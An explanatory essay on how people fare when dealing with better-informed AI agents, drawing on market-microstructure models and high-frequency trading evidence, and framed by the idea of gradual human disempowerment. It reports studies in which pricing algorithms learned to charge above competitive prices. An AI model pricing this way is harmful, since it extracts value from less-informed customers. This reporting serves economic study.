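# Informational disadvantage against AI agents and the gradual loss of human economic power

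## The question and the economics it rests on

Someone is at an informational disadvantage when they know less than the other side of a deal about what the item is worth, what it would fetch elsewhere, or how far the other side will go. Economists have studied this problem for more than half a century, mostly between people and firms. In an ordinary purchase, loan, insurance policy or job offer, the other side may now be an AI agent, an AI system with delegated authority to act, for example by trading, buying or negotiating. Such a system may respond faster than a person, draw on more data, and predict the person's choices better than the person can predict the system's. Understanding what then happens to the weaker side requires both economic theory and evidence. A larger question is whether many small losses could contribute to gradual disempowerment, a hypothesized process in which humans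 lose influence over society step by step as AI replaces them.

A 2026 car sale in Toronto shows the kind of dealing at issue. Zack Giacomelli, a funeral director, faced a large repair bill and asked the dealership BMW Toronto to buy back the 2021 X3 it had sold him. A chatbot called "Quinn" texted him questions about the car and offered 27,162.79 Canadian dollars (about US$19,386, according to the car site The Drive). Giacomelli did not know he was dealing with a machine. According to Carscoops' *He Thought He Beat A BMW Salesman On Price* (2026), which draws on reporting by CBC News, an employee soon phoned to withdraw the offer because the dealership put the car's value closer to 20,000 Canadian dollars. The chatbot had used the balance of his car loan as the price by mistake. The dealership honored the offer only after CBC News got in touch.

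The error favored the seller, so the case is not evidence of harm. But the dealership had the car in its workshop and the exact amount of the owner's debt in its software, while the owner could not see what the dealership would pay. A system that read the same records correctly could have used them to bid low, since a repair bill and a debt both suggest that the seller needs money.

Suppose that many thousands of people sell to such systems, year after year. They might keep selling and lose a little each time. They might stop selling, or sell much less often than they would like. Or they might end up selling only through an intermediary (a person, firm or AI agent that deals on someone else's behalf or stands between two parties). These are the three outcomes to test, and different people in the same market could end up in different ones. AI might also make dealing so much cheaper that people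 come out ahead even on poorer terms. In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues see the main economic promise of AI agents in lower transaction costs, which are the costs of learning prices, negotiating terms, writing contracts and checking that the other side keeps to them.

### The terms

A counterparty is the party on the other side of a transaction, so Giacomelli and BMW Toronto were each other's counterparties. Shahidi and colleagues call the person or firm that deploys an AI agent its principal. The dispute over the X3 was essentially about how much authority the dealership, as principal, had delegated to its chatbot, because the dealership at first denied that the chatbot could commit it to a price.

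Consumers have begun to use agents of their own but spend little through them. Meta's Muse books, buys and negotiates for its user (Constantin, *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent that books, buys and negotiates*, 2026), and more than 10 million people in the US and Canada set up accounts within a month and a half (CNA, *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy*, 2026). Yet the payment processor Stripe recorded only $20 million in orders from AI agents between Black Friday and Cyber Monday of 2026, against $40 billion in total payments over the same days of 2025, according to *New York Times* figures cited in *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping* (Landymore, 2026). Lack of trust is one likely reason. *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (Wahba, 2026) reports that 54% of adults have used AI for some shopping task, while 23% trust it to handle the transaction.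 None of these figures covers agents like Quinn, which act for firms.

The surplus is the gain a deal creates, measured as the buyer's highest acceptable price minus the seller's lowest. If a dealer would pay up to $20,000 for a car and its owner would take anything from $17,000, the surplus is $3,000, and the price determines how it is split. At $17,200, the owner gets $200 and the dealer gets $2,800, but the owner is still better off than without the sale. A lopsided split and an outright loss are therefore different harms, and evidence of the first does not establish the second.

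An informed trader trades because they know more about an item's value than the current price reflects, like a book collector who spots a first edition at a yard sale. An uninformed trader trades for another reason, such as needing cash or saving for retirement. Someone who sells a car to avoid a repair bill counts as uninformed, even if they know a lot about cars, because their knowledge is not why they sell.

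Adverse selection is the tendency of a better-informed party to trade mainly when the terms are bad for the other side. A dealer who pays every owner of a given model the same price will attract the cars with hidden faults, since owners of sound cars keep them or sell elsewhere. The same thing can happen to owners when the buyer is better informed. For example, suppose a car is equally likely to be worth $18,000 or $24,000 to the buyer, and only the buyer's AI agent can tell which. The owner asks for the average, $21,000. The agent accepts only when the car is worth $24,000, so the owner gets $3,000 less than the buyer would have paid in every sale, and the $18,000 cars do not sell. The average shortfall across all the cars offered is $1,500.

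All three outcomes appear in this example. Owners who keep asking $21,000 lose steadily. Owners who ask $24,000 to protect themselves lose nothing when they sell, but half of them don't sell. Owners who pay an appraiser $500 can set the right price for either car, sell it, and lose only the fee. An intermediary is worth having here as long as its valuation is honest and its fee is less than the owner would lose without it.

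A market maker is a trader who stands ready to buy at one price and sell at a slightly higher one. An airport currency booth does this when it buys euros from travelers at $1.05 and sells them at $1.15. The ten-cent difference is called the bid–ask spread. It has to cover the market maker's running costs and its losses to informed traders.

On stock exchanges these gaps are so narrow that traders measure them in basis points, or hundredths of one percent. One basis point of a $100 share is one cent. The airport booth's spread is roughly 900 basis points. Stripe's agent orders over the Black Friday weekend equaled about five basis points of its total for the year before.

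### Four advantages an AI counterparty may have

An AI counterparty may be better informed in several ways that need not go together. It may have private facts, be faster, draw better conclusions from facts both sides can see, or be better at predicting the person it deals with. People can buy or copy some of these advantages much more easily than others.

Private facts are information that the other side cannot see. A dealership has its repair files and a record of what similar cars fetched, and an insurer has its policyholders' claims history. A car owner can get some of this information by paying for an inspection or consulting a price guide, but the accumulated record of a firm's own dealings is harder to get. Shahidi and colleagues point out that companies can gain an edge with proprietary data even where access to the underlying AI models is open. That edge may well persist, because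 each new deal adds to the record and the firm has little reason to share it. Private facts can also favor the car's owner, who has driven it and knows how it starts on a cold morning.

Speed matters where prices go out of date quickly or where the first to respond wins the business. *DriveCentric introduces Acquire Agent for real-time vehicle acquisition* (Zulovich, 2026) describes an AI agent, announced in October 2026, that contacts owners immediately after they receive a trade-in valuation from a dealership. DriveCentric, which sells software to car dealers, reasons that dealers compete for attention as well as for cars, and a quick approach may well reach the owner before a second valuation does. But an owner's own AI agent could answer just as fast, and staying the fastest is harder because rivals can buy the same equipment. In most personal dealings, moreover, a slow answer does little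 harm, because the market will usually be much the same the next day.

One side can also gain an advantage by drawing better inferences from the same facts. Both sides may have the service history, the listings for similar cars and the forty pages of an insurance policy, but only one may have the patience to read it all. Shahidi and colleagues name used cars, insurance and legal services as markets where AI agents could help consumers by cross-checking sources and spotting discrepancies that would take a person hours to find. Better inference is probably the easiest advantage to copy, because a person can often rent a model much like the one the firm uses. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, add that sellers may have to compete harder if shopping agents are better informed about products than their users.

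However, renting a model does not guarantee equality. Hadfield and Koh cite bargaining experiments in which some AI agents got much better deals than others, so the side with the better agent could keep an edge even when everyone has an agent. Agents also still struggle with ordinary shopping. In a test that Wahba describes, Visa instructed 22 personal AI agents to buy a television, a laptop and a hair appliance, across 15 shopping trips each. Only 57% of the trips ended in a suitable purchase or even a suitable suggestion. Many agents misread preferences or failed to ask an obvious question, such as whether the television had to work with games.

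The remaining advantage is the firm's knowledge of the person rather than the item. A firm that has seen many thousands of customers accept or refuse its offers can estimate the lowest price a particular owner will take, and offer slightly more. In the earlier example, this could lead to a price of $17,200, when an even split of the $3,000 surplus would give $18,500. The economist Markus Brunnermeier uses the term "asymmetric understanding" for a relation in which only one side can anticipate the other's responses. A person cannot easily fix this by spending money, because someone who sells a car every few years sees too few offers to work out how the buyer's system sets them, and the firm holds the data that would reveal the pattern. Of the four advantages, this one looks the most likely to last.

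An AI agent could partly remedy a person's disadvantage. Shahidi and colleagues suggest that an agent with experience from millions of transactions could give each user the negotiating power of someone who trades all the time, and they list the wish to conceal one's identity among the reasons for using an agent. Both remedies make the person depend on an intermediary, whose own interests then matter. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse* that Meta plans to charge businesses a fee when its agent, Muse, helps them complete a sale, so Meta would earn its money from the user's counterparty.

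### Why high-frequency trading is the best precedent

Consumer dealings with AI agents are too new and too private to show what happens over many years. High-frequency trading (HFT), automated trading at very high speed by firms that usually hold their positions only briefly, has a much longer record. Within a few years, one group of stock traders became far faster than the rest. Their machines could react to news in millionths of a second, while a fund manager or a retirement saver might take minutes or days. Both groups kept trading the same shares in the same markets, which is close to an ideal experiment on the effects of that difference in speed.

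Exchanges log each order, cancellation and trade with its arrival time. A researcher with access to those logs can compare the price a slow trader paid with the price a moment later, express the difference in basis points and add it up over millions of trades. The researcher can also compare the weeks before and after some firms got a faster connection or an exchange changed its rules. No similar data exist for a car sale by text message, because the dealership keeps the conversation and nobody observes what another buyer would have offered that afternoon.

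The analogy with HFT has two serious limits, which are that exchange prices are public and orders are largely anonymous. Even a slow trader can see a share's price before buying it, and a fast firm cannot quote one price to a nervous seller and another to a patient one because it generally doesn't know who is selling. A dealer's AI agent can quote different prices to different people in private conversations. HFT is therefore good evidence about speed and fairly good evidence about inference from shared facts, but much weaker evidence about the prediction of individual people.

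The other limit is competition. Many HFT firms compete for the same orders, and a firm that accepts a spread of two cents will take business from one that charges three, so part of what the machines gain passes to slower traders. A patient with one available insurer, or a nurse in a town with one hospital, has no such protection. Even several competitors may not be enough. Hadfield and Koh review experiments in which independent pricing algorithms in repeated price-setting games reached prices above the competitive level, and they cite real-world evidence from German gasoline stations after algorithmic pricing arrived there in 2017. They also discuss simulations by Dou, Goldstein and Ji in which trading algorithms learned to trade less aggressively. Random noise in the market at times made aggressive trades look unprofitable, and the algorithms then stopped trying them. Because all of them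 traded cautiously, they kept more of the profit.

Both limits give some reason to think that stock-market losses understate what a person could lose in private dealings with a single powerful counterparty. However, someone selling a used car they own may have years of private experience with it, an advantage an ordinary investor doesn't have when trading a share.

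## How the less informed side pays in every trade

On a stock exchange, people seldom deal knowingly with someone better informed. They buy from and sell to a market maker, who usually has no inside knowledge either. They still pay for the market maker's losses to informed traders, because part of the spread between buying and selling prices covers those losses. A 1971 article published under the name Bagehot, quoted in *Dynamic Adverse Selection and Liquidity* (2022), argued that a market maker survives only if it gains more from uninformed traders than it loses to informed ones. *Bid, Ask and Transaction Prices in a Specialist Market* (Glosten and Milgrom, 1985) turned this idea into a model simple enough to work through by hand.

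### How a market maker breaks even

The market maker in the model announces an ask, the price at which it will sell one share, and a bid, the price at which it will buy one. A single trader then arrives, at random and anonymously, and buys, sells or leaves. The market maker can revise both prices before the next arrival. It has no running costs, and competition holds its expected profit on every trade at zero, so any spread between the two prices comes from information alone.

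Suppose a share will turn out to be worth either $90 or $110, with equal chance, so its expected value is $100. A fraction m of traders already know which, and they buy if the value is $110 and sell if it is $90. The rest are uninformed and are as likely to buy as to sell.

Call the ask A. The next arrival is an informed buyer with probability m/2, since informed traders buy only in the half of cases where the share is worth $110. That buyer costs the market maker 110 − A. The next arrival is an uninformed buyer with probability (1 − m)/2. That buyer pays A for a share worth $100 on average, so the market maker gains A − 100. It breaks even when

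m/2 × (110 − A) = (1 − m)/2 × (A − 100).

Multiplying out and canceling leaves A = 100 + 10m. The same steps for sellers give a bid of 100 − 10m.

The same price also follows from treating a purchase as evidence of the share's value. Because some buyers know that value, a purchase raises the probability that the share is worth $110 from one half to (1 + m)/2, which raises its expected value to 100 + 10m. The market maker therefore sets its ask at the value it will expect the share to have after someone buys it. Glosten and Milgrom describe this as a price the market maker will not regret.

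With m = 0.2, the ask is $102 and the bid is $98. Out of 100 buyers, 80 are uninformed and overpay by an average of $2 each, for a total of $160. The other 20 are informed and pay $102 for something worth $110, so they gain $8 each, which also totals $160. The market maker passes the $160 from the uninformed buyers to the informed ones and keeps none of it.

An uninformed buyer would have trouble noticing this loss. Half the time the share turns out to be worth $110 and the buyer gains $8, and half the time it is worth $90 and the buyer loses $12. The average loss of $2 shows up only over many trades. A saver who does nothing differently will also pay more if other traders become better informed.

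### What happens as more traders are informed

| Share of informed traders | Ask | Bid | Uninformed buyer overpays | Informed buyer gains | Total transfer per 100 buyers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $100.50 | $99.50 | $0.50 | $9.50 | $47.50 |
| 20% | $102 | $98 | $2 | $8 | $160 |
| 50% | $105 | $95 | $5 | $5 | $250 |
| 80% | $108 | $92 | $8 | $2 | $160 |
| 95% | $109.50 | $90.50 | $9.50 | $0.50 | $47.50 |

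As the share of informed traders grows, each uninformed buyer's cost rises steadily and each informed buyer's gain falls. The total transfer from uninformed to informed traders is largest when half the traders are informed. If AI gave nearly everyone the same information, the total transfer would be small, but the few people without that information would get very bad prices.

The table assumes that uninformed people trade at any price. In practice, some leave as the spread widens, so the market maker has fewer people from whom to recover its losses. In a version of the model where traders differ in urgency, Glosten and Milgrom find that with 30% informed traders, there may be no ask at which the market maker breaks even, and that side of the market shuts.

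The table also describes a single trade, whereas a share trades many times. After one purchase at $102, the market maker puts the chance that the share is worth $110 at 60% and moves its quotes to about $103.85 and $100. If the share really is worth $110, purchases will outnumber sales and the price will climb until the secret is worthless. Glosten and Milgrom calculate that raising the proportion of informed traders from 10% to 20% roughly doubles the spread at any given moment, but cuts the time until the price reflects nearly everything they know to about a quarter. Over the whole episode, uninformed traders as a group would then pay roughly half as much.

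That relief depends on many people trading the same thing. A used car sells once, and the next car has its own hidden faults, so the wide spread of the single trade is probably the better guide to such dealings.

*The Impact of Market Informedness on Market Makers' Profitability* (Ochedzan and Antulov-Fantulin, 2026) found a similar pattern in a computer simulation of market makers that learned by trial and error. Informed orders hurt them most when few traders were informed. Their profits then tended to rise, with some reversals, as the informed share grew and prices became more accurate. However, a market maker's profit does not measure what uninformed traders pay, since it could rise at their expense.

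### How an informed trader hides in the crowd

Traders in the Glosten–Milgrom model deal in one share at a time, so an informed trader cannot choose how large an order to place. *Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading* (Kyle, 1985) models that choice. One insider, who knows what a share will be worth, submits an order at the same time as a crowd of "noise traders", whose orders are unrelated to the share's value. Competing market makers see only the net total and use it to set the price at their best estimate of the value. A large net purchase could come from the insider or from many savers who happened to buy on the same day, so the noise traders' orders hide the insider's, an effect Kyle calls camouflage.

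In equilibrium, the price equals the starting price plus λ times the net order, where λ (lambda) is the price impact, or how many dollars the price moves for each share of net buying. An insider who buys x shares of something worth v, when the starting price is p, expects a profit of (v − p − λx) × x. Buying more shares raises the price the insider pays for all of them, which reduces the profit per share. The best order is x = (v − p)/(2λ), which on average moves the price halfway to the true value.

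The market makers choose λ to match. It equals the standard deviation of the share's value divided by twice the standard deviation of the crowd's net orders. (Standard deviation measures typical distance from the average.) Price impact therefore measures how much information the order flow contains, and it is high when the insider knows a lot and the crowd is small.

The share in the earlier example has an expected value of $100 and a standard deviation of $10. If the crowd's net orders have a standard deviation of 1,000 shares, λ is half a cent per share. An insider who knows that the share is worth $110 buys 1,000 shares, pays $105 a share on average and expects to make $5,000. Averaged over all the values the share could take, the insider's profit is also $5,000, and the crowd loses the same amount.

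The insider earns more when the crowd is bigger. If the crowd's orders double in size, each share traded moves the price half as much, so the insider trades twice as much and earns twice as much. The insider can also double the expected profit of a single auction by spreading purchases over a whole day of continuous trading, in which case the price reaches the true value only at the close. Software is well suited to splitting orders this way because it takes patience and constant recalculation.

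Kyle's model has only one informed trader. When there are many, theory does not settle whether price impact rises or falls, and *AI-Driven Alpha Decay* (2026) treats the direction as a modeling choice. In the Glosten–Milgrom tradition, adding informed traders widens the spread because any given order is more likely to come from one of them. But if many AI traders draw on similar data, their orders will be correlated, and a market maker may be able to recognize the common part and allow for it. In the paper's Kyle-style model, price impact then falls as AI's share of trading grows. The two effects could also roughly cancel, so the answer has to come from measured trading costs.

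### Why refuse a bet with someone who knows more

The uninformed traders in both models keep trading at a loss, which raises the question of why a rational person would. In *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge*, Milgrom and Stokey (1982) start with a grain trader who receives a private report on the state of the crop and wonders whether to speculate on it. They prove that the report cannot lead to any trade if everyone dislikes risk, already holds what they want given what was known before the report, and agrees on how to interpret new evidence. It must also be common knowledge that everyone finds the proposed trade acceptable, meaning that each person knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on.

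Milgrom and Stokey's no-trade theorem applies when nobody needs cash or insurance. The only motive left for a trade is then the hope of winning a bet, and the other side's willingness to take the bet is evidence that it is a bad one.

One of their examples, retold here with a harvest, shows how many steps the reasoning needs. Ann wins a dollar from Ben if the harvest is good and pays him a dollar if it is bad. There are five possible crop reports, and the chance of a good harvest is 80% under report 1, 25% under report 2, 50% under report 3, 75% under report 4 and 20% under report 5. Report 3 is the true one, but neither knows that. Ann knows only that it is 3 or 4 and, given how likely each report is in the example, puts the chance of a good harvest at two thirds. Ben knows only that it is 2 or 3 and puts the chance of a bad harvest at two thirds, so each seems to have the better side of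 the bet.

But Ben can identify report 1 and would refuse the bet if he saw it. So if Ann knew only that the report was 1 or 2, Ben's acceptance would mean it was 2, which is bad for her, so she would refuse. Ann can likewise identify report 5 and would refuse if she saw it. So if Ben knew only that the report was 4 or 5, Ann's acceptance would mean it was 4, which is bad for him, so he would refuse. Ann actually knows that the report is 3 or 4, and that Ben would refuse if it were 4. His acceptance therefore means that it is 3 and the odds are even, so she should decline if she dislikes risk at all.

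Few people reason this far, and AI agents may not either. *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents traded in a prediction market, where participants bet on whether events will happen. As the setting grew more complex, the agents struggled to work out what the others' trades implied. The hardest version was a form of a famous logic puzzle that was almost certainly in their training data. Newer models may do better, but someone who relies on an agent for protection cannot assume it will draw the right conclusion from a counterparty's "yes".

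Despite the theorem, some deals with a better-informed party are still worth making. A car owner who needs money for rent can gain from a sale even at a somewhat poor price. Glosten and Milgrom include such needs in their model, and mention job promotions, unemployment and deaths among the causes. They note that without these needs, the spread would be wide enough to prevent all trade. Someone who bets on next month's share price against a trading firm's software, with no other reason to trade, has no such gain to offset the risk that the software has better information.

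### Why informed traders need other people's reasons

If everyone refused to bet against better-informed traders, those traders would have nobody to profit from, and research would not pay. *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (Grossman and Stiglitz, 1980) showed that the need for research to be profitable creates a paradox for the view that market prices reflect all available information. If information costs money but prices reveal it perfectly, anyone can read it off the price for free, so nobody has a reason to pay for it. But if nobody pays, the price contains no information, and a trader who did pay would make a profit, so neither situation can last.

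In the Grossman–Stiglitz model, random changes in the supply of a risky asset, or noise, keep prices from revealing everything informed traders know. An uninformed trader who sees a high price cannot tell whether it reflects good news or a small supply. Informed traders therefore keep part of their advantage, and people pay for research until its cost cancels out the benefit of being informed. More noise leads more people to pay for research, just enough to leave the accuracy of prices unchanged. Cheaper information makes prices more accurate, but markets with very accurate prices are likely to be thin because traders who hold nearly the same beliefs have little reason to trade.

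The $90-or-$110 market can show how cheaper research might affect uninformed traders. An informed trader there gains 10 × (1 − m) dollars on average, where m is the informed share of trades. If finding out the value costs $8 per trade and anyone can pay it, new informed traders will keep arriving until m reaches 0.2. The $160 that uninformed buyers lose then goes entirely on research, leaving the informed traders no profit. If AI cut the cost to $1 for everyone, the informed share would rise to 90% and each remaining uninformed buyer would overpay by $9, but informed traders would still make nothing after costs. If a single firm alone had the $1 research and stayed at 20% of trades, uninformed buyers would still lose only $2 each, but the firm would keep $7 of every $8 it gained. So uninformed people's losses and the wealth that others build from them can change independently, and that wealth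 depends heavily on how exclusive the information is.

Uninformed people may still benefit from informed trading. *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* cites 2024 research on real prediction markets in which a small minority of traders were informed, and only they earned the profits that theory predicts for informed traders. Markets with informed traders also produced better forecasts, which anyone could use without placing a bet.

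### When the market maker has market power

Uninformed traders lose only what informed traders gain, assuming that the market maker knows how likely an informed trader is to arrive and that competition removes its profit. If the market maker in the example with 20% informed traders could charge $105 instead of $102 without losing any customers, the 80 uninformed buyers would overpay by $400 in total. The informed buyers' gain would fall to $100, and the market maker would keep $300. Most of the loss would then come from market power rather than information.

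*Algorithmic Pricing and Liquidity in Securities Markets* (Colliard, Foucault and Lovo, 2025) drops the assumption that market makers understand their market. In its simulations, two pricing algorithms served a million customers one after another. Each algorithm kept a running estimate of the profit from every possible price. It usually charged the price with the highest estimate and sometimes tried another at random, less often as time went on. The algorithms learned to protect themselves against informed customers, but they settled on prices above the break-even level.

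The experiment's design ruled out collusion, and Colliard and colleagues attribute the markup to noisy feedback. Undercutting a rival is profitable on average, but on any one try the customer may walk away or the asset may turn out to be worth more than its price. As prices fall, the gain from undercutting shrinks and takes more tries to detect, and by then the algorithms have nearly stopped experimenting. Adding competitors reduced the markup, whereas in the standard theory two competitors are enough to eliminate it. When losses to informed customers rose after the training phase, the algorithms raised their prices, but when those losses fell, they left prices unchanged.

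Yang (2025), in *Discussion on “Algorithmic Pricing and Liquidity in Securities Markets”*, agrees that real markets are too complex for every participant to know their structure, as the older models require. But the algorithms simulated in the original paper are very simple, and others behave differently. In the simulations of *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Market Making* (2025), an agent whose goal was to beat a rival market maker captured much of the order flow and narrowed average spreads. Whether customers pay a markup to a learning algorithm seems to depend on what its designers reward and how long it keeps experimenting.

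Market power can even help uninformed traders when much of the trading rests on private information. Glosten (1989), in *Insider Trading, Liquidity, and the Role of the Monopolist Specialist*, argues that a monopolist market maker can then keep a market more liquid than competitors would, because it can average its profits across trades. Competitive market makers have to break even on each trade, since rivals would undercut any price set to cover losses elsewhere. An uninformed person may prefer trading at a monopolist's poor price to being unable to trade.

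The market maker in these models is less informed than some of its customers. A dealership whose AI agent makes an offer for a car fits neither arrangement, because it sets the price and may also know more than the owner about what the car will sell for. Competition helps the owner only if they ask other dealers.

On an exchange, researchers can at least estimate how much of the spread is due to unequal information and how much covers the market maker's costs and profit. The price tends to stay up after a purchase that carries information, but if the spread only covers costs or profit, the price falls back when the next person sells. Glosten and Harris (1988), in *Estimating the Components of the Bid/Ask Spread*, estimated both parts using New York Stock Exchange transaction prices from 1981 to 1983, with the second part including inventory costs, clearing costs and the market maker's monopoly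 power.

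## How faster traders profit from slower ones

In the models of Glosten, Milgrom and Kyle, market makers lose money to traders who are better informed. On a modern exchange, they can also lose to traders who have the same information but act on it a few millionths of a second sooner. Latency is the delay between a signal and a response, and latency arbitrage means profiting from a quoted price just after public news has made it out of date. Critics call this sniping. In *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015) traced the practice to the way exchanges process orders and argued that other traders pay for it through wider spreads.

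### One race, step by step

Suppose five equally fast firms follow a share worth $100. One offers to sell a share at $100.10 and to buy one at $99.90. Good news then appears on a public feed and lifts the share's value to $101. All five see the news at the same moment and draw the same conclusion. The firm that made the offers tries to cancel its offer to sell at $100.10. The other four send orders to buy at that price, usually "immediate-or-cancel" orders, which expire if they cannot trade at once.

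The five messages reach the exchange within a few microseconds (millionths of a second) of one another. The matching engine, the exchange's computer for pairing buyers with sellers, processes them one at a time. If the cancellation comes first, the offer disappears and all four buy orders expire. If a buy order comes first, the firm that sent it pays $100.10 for something worth $101 and makes 90 cents. The quote's owner loses 90 cents and gets a notice that it was too late to cancel.

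Since the firms are equally fast, each message has a one-in-five chance of arriving first, and the owner avoids the loss only if its own message does. With N firms, the owner loses with probability (N − 1)/N, which is 80% for five firms and 90% for ten. Being as fast as everyone else gives the owner little protection, because its message has to arrive before every rival's.

The owner has to recover these losses from people who trade for other reasons. Suppose nine ordinary investors trade for each piece of news that moves the share's value up or down by a dollar, and each of them pays h, which is half the spread. The nine investors bring the owner 9h, and the news costs the owner 4/5 × (1 − h) on average. Each of the other firms makes 1/5 × (1 − h) from the same news by sniping. A firm will post quotes only if that pays at least as well as sniping, and competition keeps it from paying better,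 so

9h − 4/5 × (1 − h) = 1/5 × (1 − h).

This simplifies to 9h = 1 − h, so h is 10 cents, the half-spread in the example. The nine investors pay 90 cents between them, and each of the five firms ends up with 18 cents. If nobody could snipe, h would fall to zero, because the firms in this example have no other costs. The investors therefore pay a spread even though nobody has private information.

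Each firm wants more than a fifth of the 90 cents. A firm that gets one microsecond faster than the rest will win every race until its rivals buy the same equipment. Each firm then gets a fifth again, but all five have paid for the equipment. Budish (2016) describes the race in conference slides as never-ending and socially wasteful, because faster technology does not shrink the prize. To stay in the race, firms have bought microwave links, undersea cables and even space on the rooftops of exchanges.

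The same risk exists outside exchanges, wherever someone leaves an offer open. If a person lists a concert ticket for $80 and the band announces its last tour overnight, someone else's software may buy the ticket before the seller wakes up and can raise the price.

### Counting races in London

For years nobody could count these races, because standard market data include successful orders and trades but not failed attempts. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, counted them using the London Stock Exchange's full message traffic, which the UK's financial regulator required the exchange to provide. The data cover the 350 largest UK stocks over 43 trading days in the fall of 2015 and include about 2.2 billion messages.

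Aquilina and colleagues counted an event as a race when at least two participants went after the same stock at the same price, and at least one succeeded and at least one failed. Their messages also had to arrive so close together that the second sender could not have been reacting to the first. That window averaged about 200 microseconds and never exceeded 500.

The average stock in the FTSE 100, the index of the UK's 100 largest companies, had 537 races a day, or about one a minute. If messages arrived at random, there would be fewer than four apparent races a day. The winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 microseconds. In about 4% of races, the message that reached the exchange first lost, because the exchange's systems add small random delays. Races in the average stock took up a total of 0.043 seconds of the trading day but accounted for about 22% of trading volume.

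Real races were more one-sided than the five-firm example suggests. Six firms won 82% of the races and also accounted for more than 80% of the race losses. Snipers won about 90% of races, and owners who canceled in time won the other 10%. The average race had about three participants, so an owner would have had roughly a one-in-three chance if all of them were equally fast. Owners probably won less often than that because many were slower than the snipers. Participants outside the top six supplied 58% of the volume that changed hands in races and took only about 20%, while four of the top six took 57% and supplied 11%.

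The average race was worth only about £2, and roughly a fifth of races showed a loss one second later. But the total profit was large enough to affect the cost of trading. Aquilina and colleagues divided race profits by the volume traded outside races and got 0.53 basis points, or 53 cents on a $10,000 trade. (Dividing by all trading volume gives 0.42.) A household that makes one such trade a month would pay about $6 a year, and a fund that trades $10 billion a year would pay about $530,000.

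Aquilina and colleagues consider the cost of latency arbitrage too small for households to worry about when making retirement and savings decisions. It matters more to large investors, because the average spread traders actually paid was only a little over three basis points. The researchers calculate that a market design that ended latency arbitrage would cut the cost of trading by 17%.

They estimate that races are worth about £60 million a year in UK stocks and roughly $5 billion a year in stock markets worldwide, though the global figure ranges from $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion depending on how they define a race. To calculate it, they assume that race profits have the same relationship to trading volume and volatility elsewhere as they had in London in 2015. The estimate excludes futures, bonds and currencies. The racing firms don't keep all of this money, because part of it goes to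 the companies that sell them faster technology.

About 31% of price impact in London also came from races to act on news that several firms already had, whereas in Kyle's model price impact comes entirely from private information.

### What happened when it rained

The 17% saving was calculated for a hypothetical market, but weather provided a more direct test. In 2011 and 2012, most traders sent information between Chicago, where stock-index futures trade, and the New York area, where shares trade, through fiber-optic cable. A few firms had access to microwave networks that were about 30% faster. Heavy rain or snow disrupts microwaves, so these firms had to use the cable whenever a storm crossed the route.

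*Every Cloud Has a Silver Lining* (Shkilko and Sokolov, 2020) compares trading during storms with trading at other times. Storms disrupt the microwave links that the fastest firms use, and in bad weather shares in New York reacted to futures prices in Chicago two milliseconds (thousandths of a second) later than usual, which is exactly how much slower cable is than microwave. While the fastest firms lacked their lead, losses to better-informed or faster traders fell by up to 6.7% and trading costs fell by up to 5.2%. On a $10,000 trade that normally costs $3 (three basis points), a 5.2% saving is about 16 cents.

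Rain could also affect trading by making traders gloomy or sluggish. In a working version of the study, Shkilko and Sokolov (2016) checked for this by repeating the test with only rain and snow in Ohio, and the result held. All the microwave networks cross Ohio, but few financial firms have offices there.

Their study also covers a more lasting change in the winter of 2012–2013, when one of the network operators began selling price updates sent by microwave to anyone who subscribed. Trading costs and volatility fell, as they had during rain. Bill Harts, who headed an HFT lobby group called the Modern Markets Initiative, took this as a point in the industry's favor. He pointed out that some measures of market quality had worsened while only a few firms had microwave links, and recovered once access was widespread.

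Harts is right that exclusive speed caused the harm here, but wider access does not end the races. In the five-firm example, all the firms are equally fast, and investors still pay 90 cents. The London data come from more than two years after prices sent by microwave went on general sale in the US, and they still show one race a minute.

### Who pays and who stays ahead

Exchange data rarely identify who is on each side of a trade, but *The Trading Profits of High Frequency Traders* (Baron, Brogaard and Kirilenko, 2012) uses data that do, for a heavily traded futures contract on the S&P 500 index of large US companies. Whatever one futures trader gains, another loses. In August 2010, 65 high-frequency trading firms made about $23.6 million from this contract before most of their costs. The highest earners were 14 "aggressive" firms, which started at least 60% of their trades by accepting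 someone else's quote.

Other traders' losses to the aggressive firms varied by type of trader. Each contract was worth about $50,000.

| Counterparty of aggressive HFT firms | Loss per contract | Loss per $10,000 traded |
|---|---|---|
| Small traders, probably mostly individuals | $3.49 | $0.70 |
| Mid-sized traders, such as brokers and hedge funds | $2.49 | $0.50 |
| Large institutions | $1.92 | $0.38 |

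Baron and colleagues found that small traders lost almost twice as much per contract to faster traders as institutions did. The researchers had reasons to expect either group to lose more. Institutions often have better information than individuals, but they split large purchases into many orders, and software can learn to spot the pattern, while a small trader's single order reveals little.

Baron and colleagues measured every gain the HFT firms made within a minute of a trade, whatever its cause, so these losses include more than latency arbitrage. The losses also cover only trades with the most aggressive firms, so they don't represent the average cost of trading. HFT firms made about 25 cents per contract, or 5 cents per $10,000 traded, across all their trades, including those with one another.

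Baron and colleagues found that these profits held steady or rose between 2010 and 2012, even though such profits should attract competitors who drive them down. They also found that a firm's profits on one day helped predict its profits months later, and that new firms tended to do worse and were more likely to leave.

*Risk and Return in High-Frequency Trading* (Baron, Brogaard and colleagues, 2017) found much the same among 16 HFT firms that traded large Swedish stocks from 2010 to 2014. Over those five years, the fastest firm's reaction time fell from about 62 microseconds to about 10, and the other firms in the top five nearly caught up. Yet revenue remained just as concentrated in a few firms. Revenue depended on how a firm's speed ranked against its rivals', so a reaction time that led the field in 2010 would have earned far less in 2014.

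The fastest firms earned more in total than their slower rivals because they got to more opportunities first, though they earned no more per krona traded. To check whether speed was the cause, Baron and colleagues looked at two occasions when the Stockholm exchange offered faster connections to firms that kept their computers in its data center. Firms that moved up the speed ranking then earned more than firms that moved down.

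Rivals copied the leaders' speed, but a firm that became as fast as last year's leader could still be slower than this year's. The same could happen with AI agents in any market where the first to respond gets the whole deal.

### Batch auctions and speed bumps

Budish and colleagues propose ending the race with frequent batch auctions. An exchange would collect orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and then execute them together at a single price.

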